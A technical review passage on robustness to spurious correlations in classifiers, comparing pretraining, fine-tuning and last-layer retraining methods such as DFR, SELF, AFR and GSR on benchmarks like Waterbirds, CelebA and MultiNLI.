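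CXR-14 is the exception, because DFR often failed to improve the networks there. The researchers also applied DFR differently. Because the data lack one of the four groups, they fitted the new last layer to all the validation images without balancing the groups. The result is therefore weaker evidence about decodability than the other three.

The linear relation may be weaker than it looks. Izmailov and colleagues trained every network with the same default settings, which worked poorly for some vision transformers. A poorly trained network scores low on both measures, and this alone makes the points fall closer to a line. Networks with better pretraining also tend to be larger and newer, so the comparison does not show which of these properties improves the core feature.

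After DFR, the best ConvNeXt models reached a WGA of 97.2% on Waterbirds, 92.2% on CelebA and 50.6% on FMOW, compared with 91.1%, 89.4% and 41.6% for a ResNet-50 trained by ERM. These gains of about three to nine points are larger than any from robust training with a fixed base model.

### A last layer on an untouched network

To separate transferred features from newly learned ones, Izmailov and colleagues froze each network at its pretrained weights, without fine-tuning, and fitted only a last layer to the balanced validation data. The resulting WGA measures how useful the pretrained features are on their own. The change in WGA after fine-tuning is a net effect, since fine-tuning can both add and remove information about the core feature.

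A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k, the usual version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, reached 88.2% on Waterbirds in this way. Its feature extractor had never processed a Waterbirds image in training. Fine-tuning raised the figure to 92.9%. (In the comparison of training methods, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 averaged 91.1%, which would put the gain at three points instead of five.)

Stronger pretraining leaves even less to learn in fine-tuning. A ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k, the full collection with about 22,000 classes, scored 94% before fine-tuning and 94.3% after. Many of the bird species in Waterbirds are classes in ImageNet-22k, so this network had already learned from labelled photographs to tell them apart. The 97.2% result came from a second ConvNeXt Large, which had an extra round of training on ImageNet-1k between ImageNet-22k pretraining and fine-tuning.

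Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining. A training method can score well on it by leaving the pretrained features alone. ERM and group DRO had nearly equal features on Waterbirds, but this is weaker evidence about robust training because both started from a network that already supported 88.2%, which left little room for a difference. The ties on datasets where the network has to learn more are better evidence.

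Fine-tuning improved every network tested on CelebA, although pretraining still supplies a good deal of the core signal there. A frozen ConvNeXt XLarge reached 88.3%, about the same as a fine-tuned ResNet-50. Fine-tuning also consistently raised worst-group accuracy (WGA) on FMOW. Satellite images look little like the photographs in ImageNet, so the network has to learn many of the relevant features from the task itself.

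A ResNet-50 trained from random weights was not competitive with pretrained models on Waterbirds or FMOW, but it came much closer to them on CelebA. Dataset size may explain part of this difference, since CelebA has about 163,000 training images and Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because FMOW has about 77,000. Hair colour may be easier to learn from scratch than 62 kinds of land use. FMOW also shows that pretrained weights can be a useful starting point for training even when the frozen features are not good enough by themselves.

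### Sentence pairs

MultiNLI contrasts most sharply with Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues tested two sizes of BERT and two of DeBERTa, a later model of the same general type. The table gives the WGA of a new last layer before and after fine-tuning, first for predicting the relation between the sentences and then for predicting the spurious feature, the presence of a negation word.

| Model | Average accuracy after fine-tuning | Relation, before → after | Negation word, before → after |
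|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 82.3% | 37.4% → 73.8% | 69.9% → 83.6% |
| BERT-Large | 84.6% | 34.4% → 76.6% | 57.6% → 81% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 88.9% | 58.5% → 82.3% | 77% → 80% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 90.2% | 61.8% → 84.8% | 66.4% → 68.3% |

In the worst group, a linear classifier on frozen BERT is right about a third of the time, as it would be if it guessed among the three relations, so it can read almost nothing about the relation. Fine-tuning supplies most of the decodable core feature, but only if the model was pretrained. A BERT with random initial weights reached only 45.4% after training and DFR. The four models also follow the pattern of the image networks, with WGA rising about 1.4 points for every point of average accuracy.

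The last column shows whether training makes the spurious feature easier to decode. On MultiNLI it did, strongly for BERT and hardly at all for DeBERTa-Large. On CelebA, gender became harder to decode in many networks. Waterbirds and FMOW showed no consistent trend.

Hermann and Lampinen's experiments on synthetic images suggest a reason for the difference. A feature that was merely correlated with the label became more decodable only when the correlation was strong. Gender alone is a weak guide to hair colour in CelebA, while a negation word is good evidence of a contradiction. But the background in Waterbirds is a stronger cue than either, and it did not consistently become more decodable. The pretrained networks may already have encoded the background so well that training had little to add.

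Fine-tuning BERT made both the spurious and the core feature easier to decode, so a decodable spurious feature doesn't imply that the core feature is missing. Still, the negation word on MultiNLI was easiest to decode, at 94.9%, from the BERT that started with random weights, which had the worst features for the task itself of the three BERT-Base models in the pretraining comparison. Detecting a "no" or a "never" is much easier than comparing two sentences, and a network can evidently learn to do it without pretraining.

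### Convolutional networks and transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them, whereas a convolutional layer combines only neighbouring positions. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, compared the two designs after fine-tuning on Waterbirds. Their convolutional networks were BiT models, which are based on ResNets. For both designs, they used published models pretrained on ImageNet-1k, which has 1.3 million images, or on ImageNet-21k, the full ImageNet collection. The table gives WGA without retraining the last layer.

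| Architecture | Parameters | Pretrained on ImageNet-1k | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base | 86 million | 44.6% | 89.3% |
| Transformer, small | 22 million | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| Transformer, tiny | 6 million | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| BiT ResNet-50, triple width | 211 million | 60.3% | 80.5% |
| BiT ResNet-101 | 43 million | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| BiT ResNet-50 | 24 million | 63.5% | 75.1% |

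With the larger pretraining set, the base transformer beats a convolutional network more than twice its size by nearly nine points. With the smaller set, every transformer is worse than every convolutional network. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that transformers lack convolutional networks' built-in assumptions about neighbouring pixels and need more data to compensate. However, the two transformer columns differ in more than the amount of data, because the versions trained on ImageNet-1k, called DeiT, also used different data augmentation in pretraining.

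The researchers looked for an explanation in the attention mechanism. As they shortened the distance over which patches could attend to each other, WGA fell steadily, and at the tightest limit the network misclassified every example in the smallest group. They conclude that global attention makes the network more robust. But they applied the limit only at test time, to a network trained without it. Disabling a part that a network depends on will usually lower its accuracy, and the drop is likely to be largest for the hardest group.

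Izmailov and colleagues replied with results from a convolutional network, ConvNeXt Large. With the larger pretraining set, it had a WGA of 88.9% on Waterbirds before DFR, against 89.3% for the base transformer. That difference is smaller than the variation between the transformer's runs. Across all the networks they tested, they saw no qualitative difference between the two designs, and networks of both types with higher average accuracy had higher WGA after DFR. These results count against the broader claim that the transformer design itself gives resistance to spurious correlations, though the transformer may still make better use of its parameters, since ConvNeXt Large is the bigger network.

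Pretraining does not remove the need for minority examples either. Ghosal and colleagues deleted up to 90% of the waterbirds on land before fine-tuning, leaving about five images. The BiT ResNet-50's accuracy fell almost to chance. The small transformer declined less steeply but also made many errors. They did not refit either network's last layer afterward, so it isn't known how much of the decline came from the features.

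### Model size and long fine-tuning

Larger networks also do better in the table above, at least after pretraining on the larger collection. That seems to contradict Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, who found that widening a network lowered its WGA. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, studied how model size affects WGA in pretrained models. They used six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 for images and five of BERT for text, from 3.4 to 101 million parameters. They balanced the classes and trained each model nearly to convergence.

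When the classes were balanced by a suitable method, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy (WGA). WGA rose with size by up to 12 points among models large enough to fit every training example, and by up to 40 points among smaller models. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it kept rising well past the size at which models fit all the training data, while on CivilComments it fell slightly after that point. When the classes were unbalanced or balanced by the wrong method, larger models did no better or even did worse.

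This does not refute the earlier theory about memorisation, because the experiments vary both model size and feature quality. A larger pretrained model has more parameters, but it usually also has better features, which make the core feature easier for a classifier to use. LaBonte and colleagues also repeated earlier tests on pretrained ResNets with balanced classes. On Waterbirds, balancing made the trend with model size much more favourable, whether they trained the whole network or only the last layer. On CelebA, it raised WGA at every size without changing the trend.

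Which balancing method is suitable depends on which class the small groups are in. Waterbirds has 3.31 landbirds for every waterbird. Randomly discarding landbirds until the classes are equal cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, and WGA falls. In CelebA, the only small group, blond men, is in the smaller class. Discarding non-blond people keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%, so WGA improves.

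On CelebA and CivilComments, reweighting the classes, by sampling or in the loss, made WGA collapse during long training until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the minority group within the smaller class. As a compromise, they propose discarding part of the larger class, for instance until the ratio is 2:1, and then sampling both classes equally often. This method gave the best WGA on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%), while discarding alone was best on CelebA (74.1%).

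Such a collapse seems to happen mostly in the last layer, even though it looks like fine-tuning has destroyed the core feature. When Izmailov and colleagues reweighted the classes on CelebA, long training lowered WGA by about 31 points when measured before DFR, but by only about one point when measured after it.

Long fine-tuning can also improve accuracy on minority images. When Ghosal and colleagues trained a small transformer on Waterbirds, average accuracy stopped rising after 30 epochs, but accuracy on minority images kept rising until about epoch 50. They did not balance the classes, so they did not repeat rare images more often than others.

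After choosing the best balancing method for each dataset, LaBonte and colleagues measured how widely each group's feature vectors scatter around the group's mean. They used the largest eigenvalue of the group's covariance matrix, which is the variance in the direction of greatest spread. In almost every class, the minority group had the larger eigenvalue. The class with the biggest difference in spread usually also had the biggest gap in accuracy. A wide scatter makes it harder for a linear classifier to keep a group on the right side of its boundary, so this could explain errors that remain after balancing. But part of the difference may be an artefact, because the largest eigenvalue tends to be too high in a small sample, and the smallest Waterbirds group has only 56 training images.

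### How fine-tuning distorts features

Fine-tuning can also harm the feature extractor itself. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyse how this happens when the test data differ strongly from the training data. Their model is a two-layer linear network for regression. A matrix B turns the input x into features, and a last layer v turns the features into the output vᵀBx. If the rows of X are the training inputs and Y contains the correct outputs, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

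$$2\,v\,(X B^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

The update to B is a combination of the training inputs, so training changes how B treats directions that occur in those inputs and leaves all other directions unchanged. The last layer adjusts to the changed features and is then no longer right for test inputs from the unchanged directions.

An example with two inputs and one feature shows the effect. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has found the perfect feature, B = (1, 1), so the right last layer is v = 1. In the training data, x₂ is always zero, so fine-tuning never changes the second entry of B. It changes v and the first entry of B until their product is 1, while the difference between their squares stays constant.

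| Training | v at the start | v at the end | B at the end | Learned output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | x₁ + x₂ |
| Fine-tuning | 0 | 0.79 | (1.27, 1) | x₁ + 0.79x₂ |
| Fine-tuning | 2 | 1.82 | (0.55, 1) | x₁ + 1.82x₂ |
| Last layer first, then fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | x₁ + x₂ |

All four networks fit the training data perfectly, but the two that went straight to fine-tuning are wrong whenever x₂ is not zero. Stopping early would not have prevented this, because v never passes through 1 during training. Unlike the collapse on CelebA, this failure is in the feature extractor, so refitting the last layer afterwards would not fully correct it. In the second row, x₁ needs a weight of 0.79 and x₂ a weight of 1, and a single v cannot provide both.

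Kumar and colleagues prove a general version. If the pretrained features are good enough and the last layer starts far from the right one, the test error of fine-tuning stays above a positive bound throughout training. As the pretrained features approach perfect ones, the ratio of the error from fitting only the last layer to the error from fine-tuning approaches zero. But if the pretrained features are flawed, fine-tuning has lower error on data like the training set because it can correct them.

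The remedy, which follows from the last row of the table, is to fit the last layer with the feature extractor frozen, then fine-tune the whole network starting from that fitted layer. The last layer then needs little further change, so fine-tuning alters the features much less. The researchers tested this on ten shifts between training and test data. The table gives accuracy on the shifted test data for five of them and the average for all ten.

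| Training data → test data | Fine-tuning | Last layer only | Last layer, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches → photographs, clip art, paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Some subtypes of animal → other subtypes | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) → another collection (STL) | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 → a close imitation of it | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Satellite images of North America → Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
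| Average of ten shifts | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

On new data like the training set, the averages were 85.1%, 82.9% and 85.7%, so the two-step method lost no accuracy there. Measurements of the feature vectors support the proposed mechanism. Ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 moved them about 30 times as far as the two-step method did. As the theory predicts, the vectors of inputs like the training data moved further than those of the shifted test data in every case except ordinary fine-tuning on the satellite images.

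None of these ten shifts is a spurious correlation like the one in Waterbirds. The theorem is about directions missing from the training data, whereas the minority groups in Waterbirds show familiar birds on familiar backgrounds, in combinations that are rare in the training set but present. Izmailov and colleagues give exact Waterbirds figures for two networks, and fine-tuning did not lower the WGA after DFR for either. The two-step remedy would not correct the weighting on Waterbirds either, because a last layer fitted to the ordinary training data learns to use the background, and fine-tuning would start from that layer. To remove the correlation, the first step would need balanced data, a variant that Kumar and colleagues had no reason to test.

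### What determines how much is kept

The overlap between pretraining data and task matters in both stages. It explains why a frozen network does so well on Waterbirds, and the distortion argument depends on it. Kumar and colleagues chose pretrained networks to suit their tasks. For satellite images they used a network pretrained on unlabelled satellite images, and for sketches they used CLIP, which was trained on captioned web images that include many sketches. They expect that fine-tuning might have done better than a new last layer on these tasks if they had used ordinary ImageNet pretraining. The new last layer's seven-point average advantage therefore applies to cases where the pretraining data matches the task well.

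Overlap does not help if the pretraining objective did not preserve the feature in a form that a linear classifier can use. BERT was pretrained on an enormous amount of text, but learning to fill in missing words did not let a linear classifier recover the relation between two sentences from its final vector. The choice of objective mattered less for images. Izmailov and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 pretrained on the labels of ImageNet-1k with three pretrained on the same images without labels, using DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which train a network to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same image. Pretraining on labels was best overall, but the others came close.

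When pretraining is weaker, fine-tuning the whole network can work better than training only a new last layer. In the animal subtype experiment, Kumar and colleagues switched to a network pretrained with an older version of MoCo, the same label-free method, whose ImageNet accuracy was ten points lower. Fine-tuning then reached 71% accuracy on the new subtypes, compared with 66% for a new last layer, because the weaker features had less worth preserving and more room for improvement.

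How far fine-tuning moves the features depends on the starting point of the last layer and on settings such as the learning rate. On the satellite images, ordinary fine-tuning rose from 32.0% to 40.2% when the researchers chose the learning rate and stopping time using images from the test regions, which put it above the new last layer's 37.1%. Averaged over the ten shifts, fine-tuning still scored lower than the new last layer when tuned this way, at 61.3% against 67.1%. When the training labels are noisy, Ye and colleagues' method of freezing part of the pretrained features limits the movement more directly.

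Larger pretraining datasets should favour frozen features over fine-tuned ones, and the CLIP results fit this expectation. A CLIP vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet correctly classified 52.4% of the paintings, cartoons and other renditions in ImageNet-R, while the same network with only a new last layer correctly classified 70.6%. But CLIP is the most broadly pretrained model in these experiments, which date from 2022 to 2024. They don't include large language models used as classifiers or the later label-free image models DINOv2 and DINOv3, so they cannot show whether average accuracy still predicts how well the core feature can be decoded in such models. The same frozen-network test can be applied to these models, but its result is harder to interpret because web-scale pretraining data makes it difficult to find a benchmark whose core feature the network has not already learned.

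## Can the last layer be retrained without group labels?

DFR needs group labels for its held-out set, and a developer who does not know which feature is spurious cannot supply them. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) found that retraining on held-out data with the same mix of groups as the training set often raised WGA when they sampled every class equally often. This is surprising because the background predicts the bird as well in this data as in the training set, so a new last layer could still lower its loss by using the background, as the old one did.

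LaBonte and colleagues compared training the whole network by ERM on all the data with training it on a random 95% and retraining the last layer on the other 5%. Both stages sampled the classes equally often, and the settings were fixed in advance, so group labels were used only to measure the result. Splitting the data raised WGA on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, by up to 17 points, and lowered it on MultiNLI. They called this a "free lunch" and left the cause open, since the groups were equally unbalanced in both parts.

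They also retrained the last layer on a held-out half of each dataset's validation set. For the ERM baseline in the table, they added this half to the training data. All values are WGA in percent. CivilComments has four groups.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, classes balanced | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Last layer retrained, no balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
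| Last layer retrained, classes balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Last layer retrained, groups balanced (their DFR) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Class-balanced retraining matches DFR on Waterbirds, comes close on CivilComments, and falls well short on the other two datasets. Averaged over all four, it reaches 94% of DFR's WGA, compared with 76% for retraining without balancing.

A further experiment tested how many minority examples retraining the last layer requires. It started from a group-balanced set and replaced examples of the worst group with examples from other groups in the same class. On CelebA, the balanced set had 92 images per group. With a quarter of the worst group left, it had 23 blond men, 161 blond women and 92 non-blond people of each gender. Across the four datasets, the first quarter of the worst-group data produced on average 67% of the total gain over ERM,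 so a held-out set can be useful even when its groups are far from equal in size.

### Selecting examples by disagreement

To come closer to DFR's performance on CelebA and MultiNLI, LaBonte and colleagues proposed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF). SELF picks a small number of held-out examples that are likely to come from minority groups. It then continues training the existing last layer on them, with the classes balanced, because a new layer could overfit such a small set.

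One way to choose examples for retraining is to take those the model misclassifies, as Just Train Twice does. Another is to compare two versions of the model and take the examples on which their predicted probabilities differ most. The second version can be a copy saved early in training, or the same model with some of its last-layer inputs randomly switched off (dropout).

The toy classifier shows why disagreement between two versions of it should identify minority examples. Suppose one version has a core weight of 2 and a spurious weight of 3, and the other has weights of 1 and 3. On a majority example, their scores are 5 and 4, so their probabilities for the correct class are 0.99 and 0.98, a difference of 0.01. On a minority example, their scores are −1 and −2, so the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.12, a difference of 0.15. It doesn't matter which version relies more on the spurious feature.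 LaBonte and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a linear last layer with core, spurious and irrelevant features.

| How SELF picks examples | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 91.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 |
| Errors of the final model | 92.6 | 83.0 | 62.7 | 72.2 |
| Errors of the early model | 92.2 | 80.4 | 65.8 | 73.3 |
| Disagreement under dropout | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.9 | 68.7 |
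| Disagreement with the early model | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |

Disagreement with the early model is the most consistent choice and comes within about three points of DFR on every dataset. It also needs fewer class labels, because a developer can compare the two models' predictions before labelling anything. SELF then needs labels only for the chosen examples, sometimes as few as 20 and always less than 3% of the held-out set. Choosing misclassified examples fails on CivilComments, where the early model has higher WGA than the final one, contrary to what Just Train Twice assumes.

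This account doesn't easily explain the first row. A random sample has no better group balance than the data it comes from, yet random SELF beat class-balanced retraining on CelebA by 6.5 points. The standard deviation between runs was 6.4 points, so the lead may be luck. It may also come from tuning, because SELF's n and other settings were tuned by WGA on a small validation set with group labels, while class-balanced retraining used fixed settings. Tuning could also explain some of the gain in the other rows. LaBonte and colleagues infer that properties of the chosen examples other than their group balance also matter.

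### Weighting examples by the model's errors

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) keeps all the held-out examples and gives them different weights. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network by ERM on 80% of the training set and use the remaining 20% to retrain the last layer. (This is a different Qiu from the first author of *Complexity Matters*.) Let p_i be the probability that the ERM model gives to the correct class of held-out example i, and let β_y be one divided by the number of held-out examples in class y. The weight of the example is

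$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma p_j}}$$

The constant γ determines how strongly AFR favours examples that the model gets wrong. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.10 weighs e^(4 × 0.85), or about 30 times, as much as one of the same class with p = 0.95. With γ = 0, only the factor β is left, and AFR reduces to class-balanced retraining. The new last-layer weights w minimise

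$$\sum_i \mu_i\, \ell_i(w) + \lambda\, \|w-\hat w\|^2$$

where ŵ are the old weights. The second term keeps the new layer close to the old one, so that it does not sacrifice the majority or overfit the few examples with large weights.

AFR needs held-out examples that the network has not trained on. A converged network gives nearly every example in its own training set a p close to 1, including the minority examples it has memorised. On new examples, it makes most of its errors on the minority, so Qiu and colleagues do not need to stop the first stage early, which Just Train Twice requires.

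On Waterbirds with γ = 4.4, the four groups carry 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, against 73%, 4%, 1% and 22% of the images. This more even weighting reduces the effective amount of data. The held-out fifth of the training set has 959 images, but the roughly 11 that show waterbirds on land carry 31% of the weight. Qiu and colleagues measure the reduction with the effective sample size 1/Σμ_i², the number of equally weighted examples that would give equally stable averages. Those 11 images alone keep it below about 115.

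| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments (16 groups) | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 | 4.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 | 52.3 |
| AFR | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 68.7 | 56.0 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 59.8 |

The X-ray task is to detect pneumonia in images from two sources, with the source as the spurious feature, much as in the study by Zech and colleagues. ERM gets 95.3% of these images right on average and 4.4% in the worst group. AFR raises WGA to 56.0% but lowers average accuracy to 70.1%. Elsewhere the loss in average accuracy is between one and about four points. AFR adds about 6% to the training time of ERM, while Just Train Twice adds 205%. (The figures for Just Train Twice come from other publications, and on Waterbirds the comparison that Park and colleagues reproduce gives it only 72.0%.)

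AFR fits the last layer without group labels, but Qiu and colleagues use a group-labelled validation set to choose γ, λ and the stopping time by WGA. They need very few labels for this. On Waterbirds, five labelled images were enough to bring AFR close to its best result, whereas DFR fitted to the same five images did worse than ERM. Five images were probably enough because the choice of γ matters little. They can hardly identify the best γ, but AFR clearly improved WGA at every γ from 0 to 30.

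AFR trails DFR by six points on CelebA, and no choice of γ would close the gap. The ERM model does worst on blond men and second worst on blond women, who outnumber blond men 16 to one. If a blond man and a blond woman have the same p, AFR must give them the same weight, so most of the additional weight goes to women. The men get too little weight with γ = 0, while γ = 4 improves accuracy for both blond groups but lowers it for the others. Qiu and colleagues also trained a small neural network to balance the groups as well as possible by computing weights from the ERM predictions and the class label. The network did not balance CelebA either, and the function it found was close to AFR's exponential. With weights that use the group labels, the same procedure reached a WGA of 86%.

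### What explains the free lunch

Hill and colleagues first suspected that the two-stage procedure had an advantage of its own. They based this on neural collapse, in which the feature vectors of each class shrink towards the class mean late in training. The majority group dominates that mean, so a last layer trained on collapsed vectors could perform poorly on the minority group. The vectors of held-out images do not collapse, so a max-margin classifier fitted to them might perform more evenly across groups.

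They tested the first step by measuring the ratio of the spread of the vectors within classes to the spread between class means, which goes to zero under neural collapse. Computing this ratio exactly for a ResNet-50 would take about 150 gigabytes of memory, so they devised an estimate that needs about two megabytes. After an initial drop, the ratio stayed roughly constant, even when training ran for more than three times the usual number of steps. It was also similar on the training and held-out sets. Neural collapse therefore cannot explain the difference between the two stages on these benchmarks.

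The second step also failed. The retrained layers were still far from the max-margin direction, and a group's smallest margin correlated only weakly with its test accuracy, with coefficients between −0.14 and 0.53.

Their other explanation is that retraining helps when the held-out set has better group balance than the training set. They tested this by setting the ratio of minority to majority examples separately for each stage, at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. They removed examples to reach each ratio, kept the amount of data in each stage constant and balanced the classes throughout. The ERM baseline also received the held-out examples, so neither method had more data.

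Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out ratio was higher than the training ratio, and it did worse than ERM when the held-out ratio was lower. A last layer retrained at a given ratio had about the same WGA as a whole network trained at that ratio, most clearly on CivilComments. The average correlation between the WGA of the retrained and ERM models was 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments. It was weaker on MultiNLI (0.80) and CelebA (0.74), where one of the five coefficients was only 0.35. Each coefficient compares results at only five ratios, so the experimental comparison is stronger evidence than the correlations. A small Swin Transformer showed the same pattern on the two image datasets.

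On the benchmarks in their original proportions, retraining the last layer on data with the training set's mix of groups also never outperformed ERM by more than the variation between runs when neither stage used class balancing.

Hill and colleagues then explain the earlier gains separately for each dataset. On CelebA and CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues trained their ERM baseline by drawing the classes equally often, which makes WGA collapse in long training runs. Retraining only the last layer avoids that collapse, so it was being compared with a weak baseline. On Waterbirds, the last layer was retrained on validation images, which have better group balance than the training images. This explains the results on validation data, but not any gain on Waterbirds from splitting the training images alone, because both parts then have the same group mix.

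### How balancing classes balances groups

Class balancing changes the mix of groups whenever the small groups belong to the small class. On CelebA, it roughly triples the share of blond men, to 2.9% of the training data. The ratio of blond women to blond men stays at 16 to 1, because class balancing cannot change proportions within a class.

The effect on the other datasets follows from the group sizes in their validation sets, from which LaBonte and colleagues took their held-out data. The last column shows how much of DFR's WGA gain over unbalanced retraining they achieved with class balancing, which needs no group labels.

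| Dataset | Smallest group's share | Smallest share after class balancing | Share with equal groups | Part of DFR's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11% | 25% | 25% | All |
| CivilComments | 4.7% | 18.6% | 25% | 94% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 3.0% | 25% | 71% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 0.7% | 17% | 2% |

The datasets rank in the same order by the last column as by the group balance achieved. On Waterbirds, the two backgrounds are already equally common within each class of the validation set, so balancing the classes balances the groups exactly. MultiNLI's classes are already equal in size, so class balancing does nothing. Hill and colleagues' explanation predicts this pattern, though four datasets are too few to establish a general rule. CelebA also fits the finding that the first few minority examples matter most, since a minority share of only 3% produces most of the gain.

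Hill and colleagues combined four ways of treating the classes in ERM with the same four in retraining. Three of these pairings, one on CelebA and two on CivilComments, beat every ERM model by at least one standard deviation. Group balance alone does not predict these gains, and the researchers suggest that the particular examples chosen for retraining matter. With 16 pairings per dataset and three runs of each, a few differences of this size could also arise by chance.

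Class-balanced retraining of the last layer could repair a network whose first stage had used an unsuitable method of class balancing. On CelebA, weighting the classes in the ERM loss gave very poor worst-group accuracy. Retraining the last layer raised it to within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced ERM model's.

### How much weight a rare class needs

A developer who balances by weights must decide how large they should be. The usual choice is the inverse of the frequency, so a class that makes up 20% of the data gets four times the weight of the other. Stromberg and colleagues show that this is too little when the last layer has many features relative to the number of held-out examples. Let π be the share of the rare class and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples. In their model, the weight that gives both classes the same error is

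$$\rho = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}$$

The first term is the usual weight. The second is close to zero when data are plentiful (δ near zero) and exactly zero when the classes are equally common. With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the weight is 4 + 3 × 0.2/0.2 = 7. If we further assume that increasing a class's weight always lowers its error and raises the other's, this weight also minimises the error of the worse class.

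The formula holds only if δ is less than 2π. Above that, no finite weight makes the two errors equal, and the rare class always has the higher error. Stromberg and colleagues also compare weighting with discarding examples of the common class. Discarding leaves fewer examples for the same number of features, so it raises δ to δ/(2π), here from 0.2 to 0.5. If the class means are four standard deviations apart, their formulas give a worst-class error of 5.5% with the best weight and 9.1% after discarding.

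The derivation assumes two classes with normally distributed features, a squared-error loss, and numbers of features and examples that both grow without limit. In tests with a ResNet-34, the best weight again grew with δ, both when classifying CelebA photographs by straight hair and when distinguishing trucks from aeroplanes. Real features are correlated, so the researchers replace the number of features with a smaller effective dimension when they apply the formula to images.

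Their analysis concerns classes, and the advice does not carry over directly to groups. Kirichenko and colleagues discard examples in DFR, and Hill and colleagues found that discarding consistently beat weighting for DFR on CelebA, the opposite of what the formulas suggest. The theory probably does not cover the CelebA groups. Half the validation set has about 9,900 images for 2,048 features, so δ is 0.21, and a group would have to make up more than 10% of the data to satisfy the condition, but blond men make up 0.9%. A lower effective dimension would relax this limit, but it would have to be below about 180 for blond men to satisfy the condition.

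### Why equal groups are not always best

DFR gives every group the same weight, which minimises the average of the group losses. But WGA depends only on the worst group, and a group that is harder to classify may need more weight than the others. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore learns the weights instead of fixing them. Its method, GSR, still needs group labels, because it uses the same group-labelled validation data as DFR, but to set the weights of other examples rather than to fit the last layer directly.

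GSR trains the network by ERM on about 90% of the training set and keeps the rest for retraining, without group labels. It splits the validation set in two, one half as a target for setting the weights and the other for choosing the model. Each round fits the last layer to the weighted held-out examples and computes how the loss on the target would change if example i had slightly more weight:

$$\frac{\mathrm{d} L_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{d} w_i} = -\,\nabla L_{\text{target}}^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

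Here w_i is the example's weight, the gradients are with respect to the last layer's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. GSR raises the weight of examples that would lower the target loss, and it emphasises the groups whose loss is currently highest. The formula requires a strictly convex loss and the inverse of H, which are feasible for a last layer with a penalty on its squared weights but not for a whole network. Leaving out H lowered the average WGA over four benchmarks from 82.5% to 79.4%.

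In the best models, the minority groups had gained weight, but total weight still differed between groups, and weights varied widely within each group. DFR averaged 81.5% on the same benchmarks, one point below GSR. GSR's lead comes from MultiNLI (78.5% against 74.7%) and CivilComments (71.7% against 70.1%), while it was 1.3 points behind on CelebA. The lead on MultiNLI could come from more data rather than unequal weights, since a tenth of that training set is about 20,600 sentence pairs, whereas a balanced sample for DFR has at most 3,678.

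Hill and colleagues found more direct evidence on MultiNLI, where worst-group accuracy fell as the group ratio approached 1. They cite Qiao and colleagues for the explanation that the best mix for this dataset has more majority than minority examples.

Learning the weights also makes retraining more robust to wrong labels. When Qiao and colleagues made up to 40% of the held-out class labels wrong, test WGA fell only slightly, because GSR gave mislabelled minority examples almost no weight. In AFR, a mislabelled example usually has a low p, so the formula gives it a large weight.

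### Choosing a model without group labels

AFR still requires choosing γ, and SELF requires choosing n. Average accuracy is a poor guide for these choices because it favours reliance on the spurious feature. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2024) proposes EVaLS, which avoids group labels for this tuning step too. EVaLS splits the validation set in half. It takes the k highest-loss and k lowest-loss examples of each class from the first half, as stand-ins for the minority and majority groups, and retrains the last layer on them.

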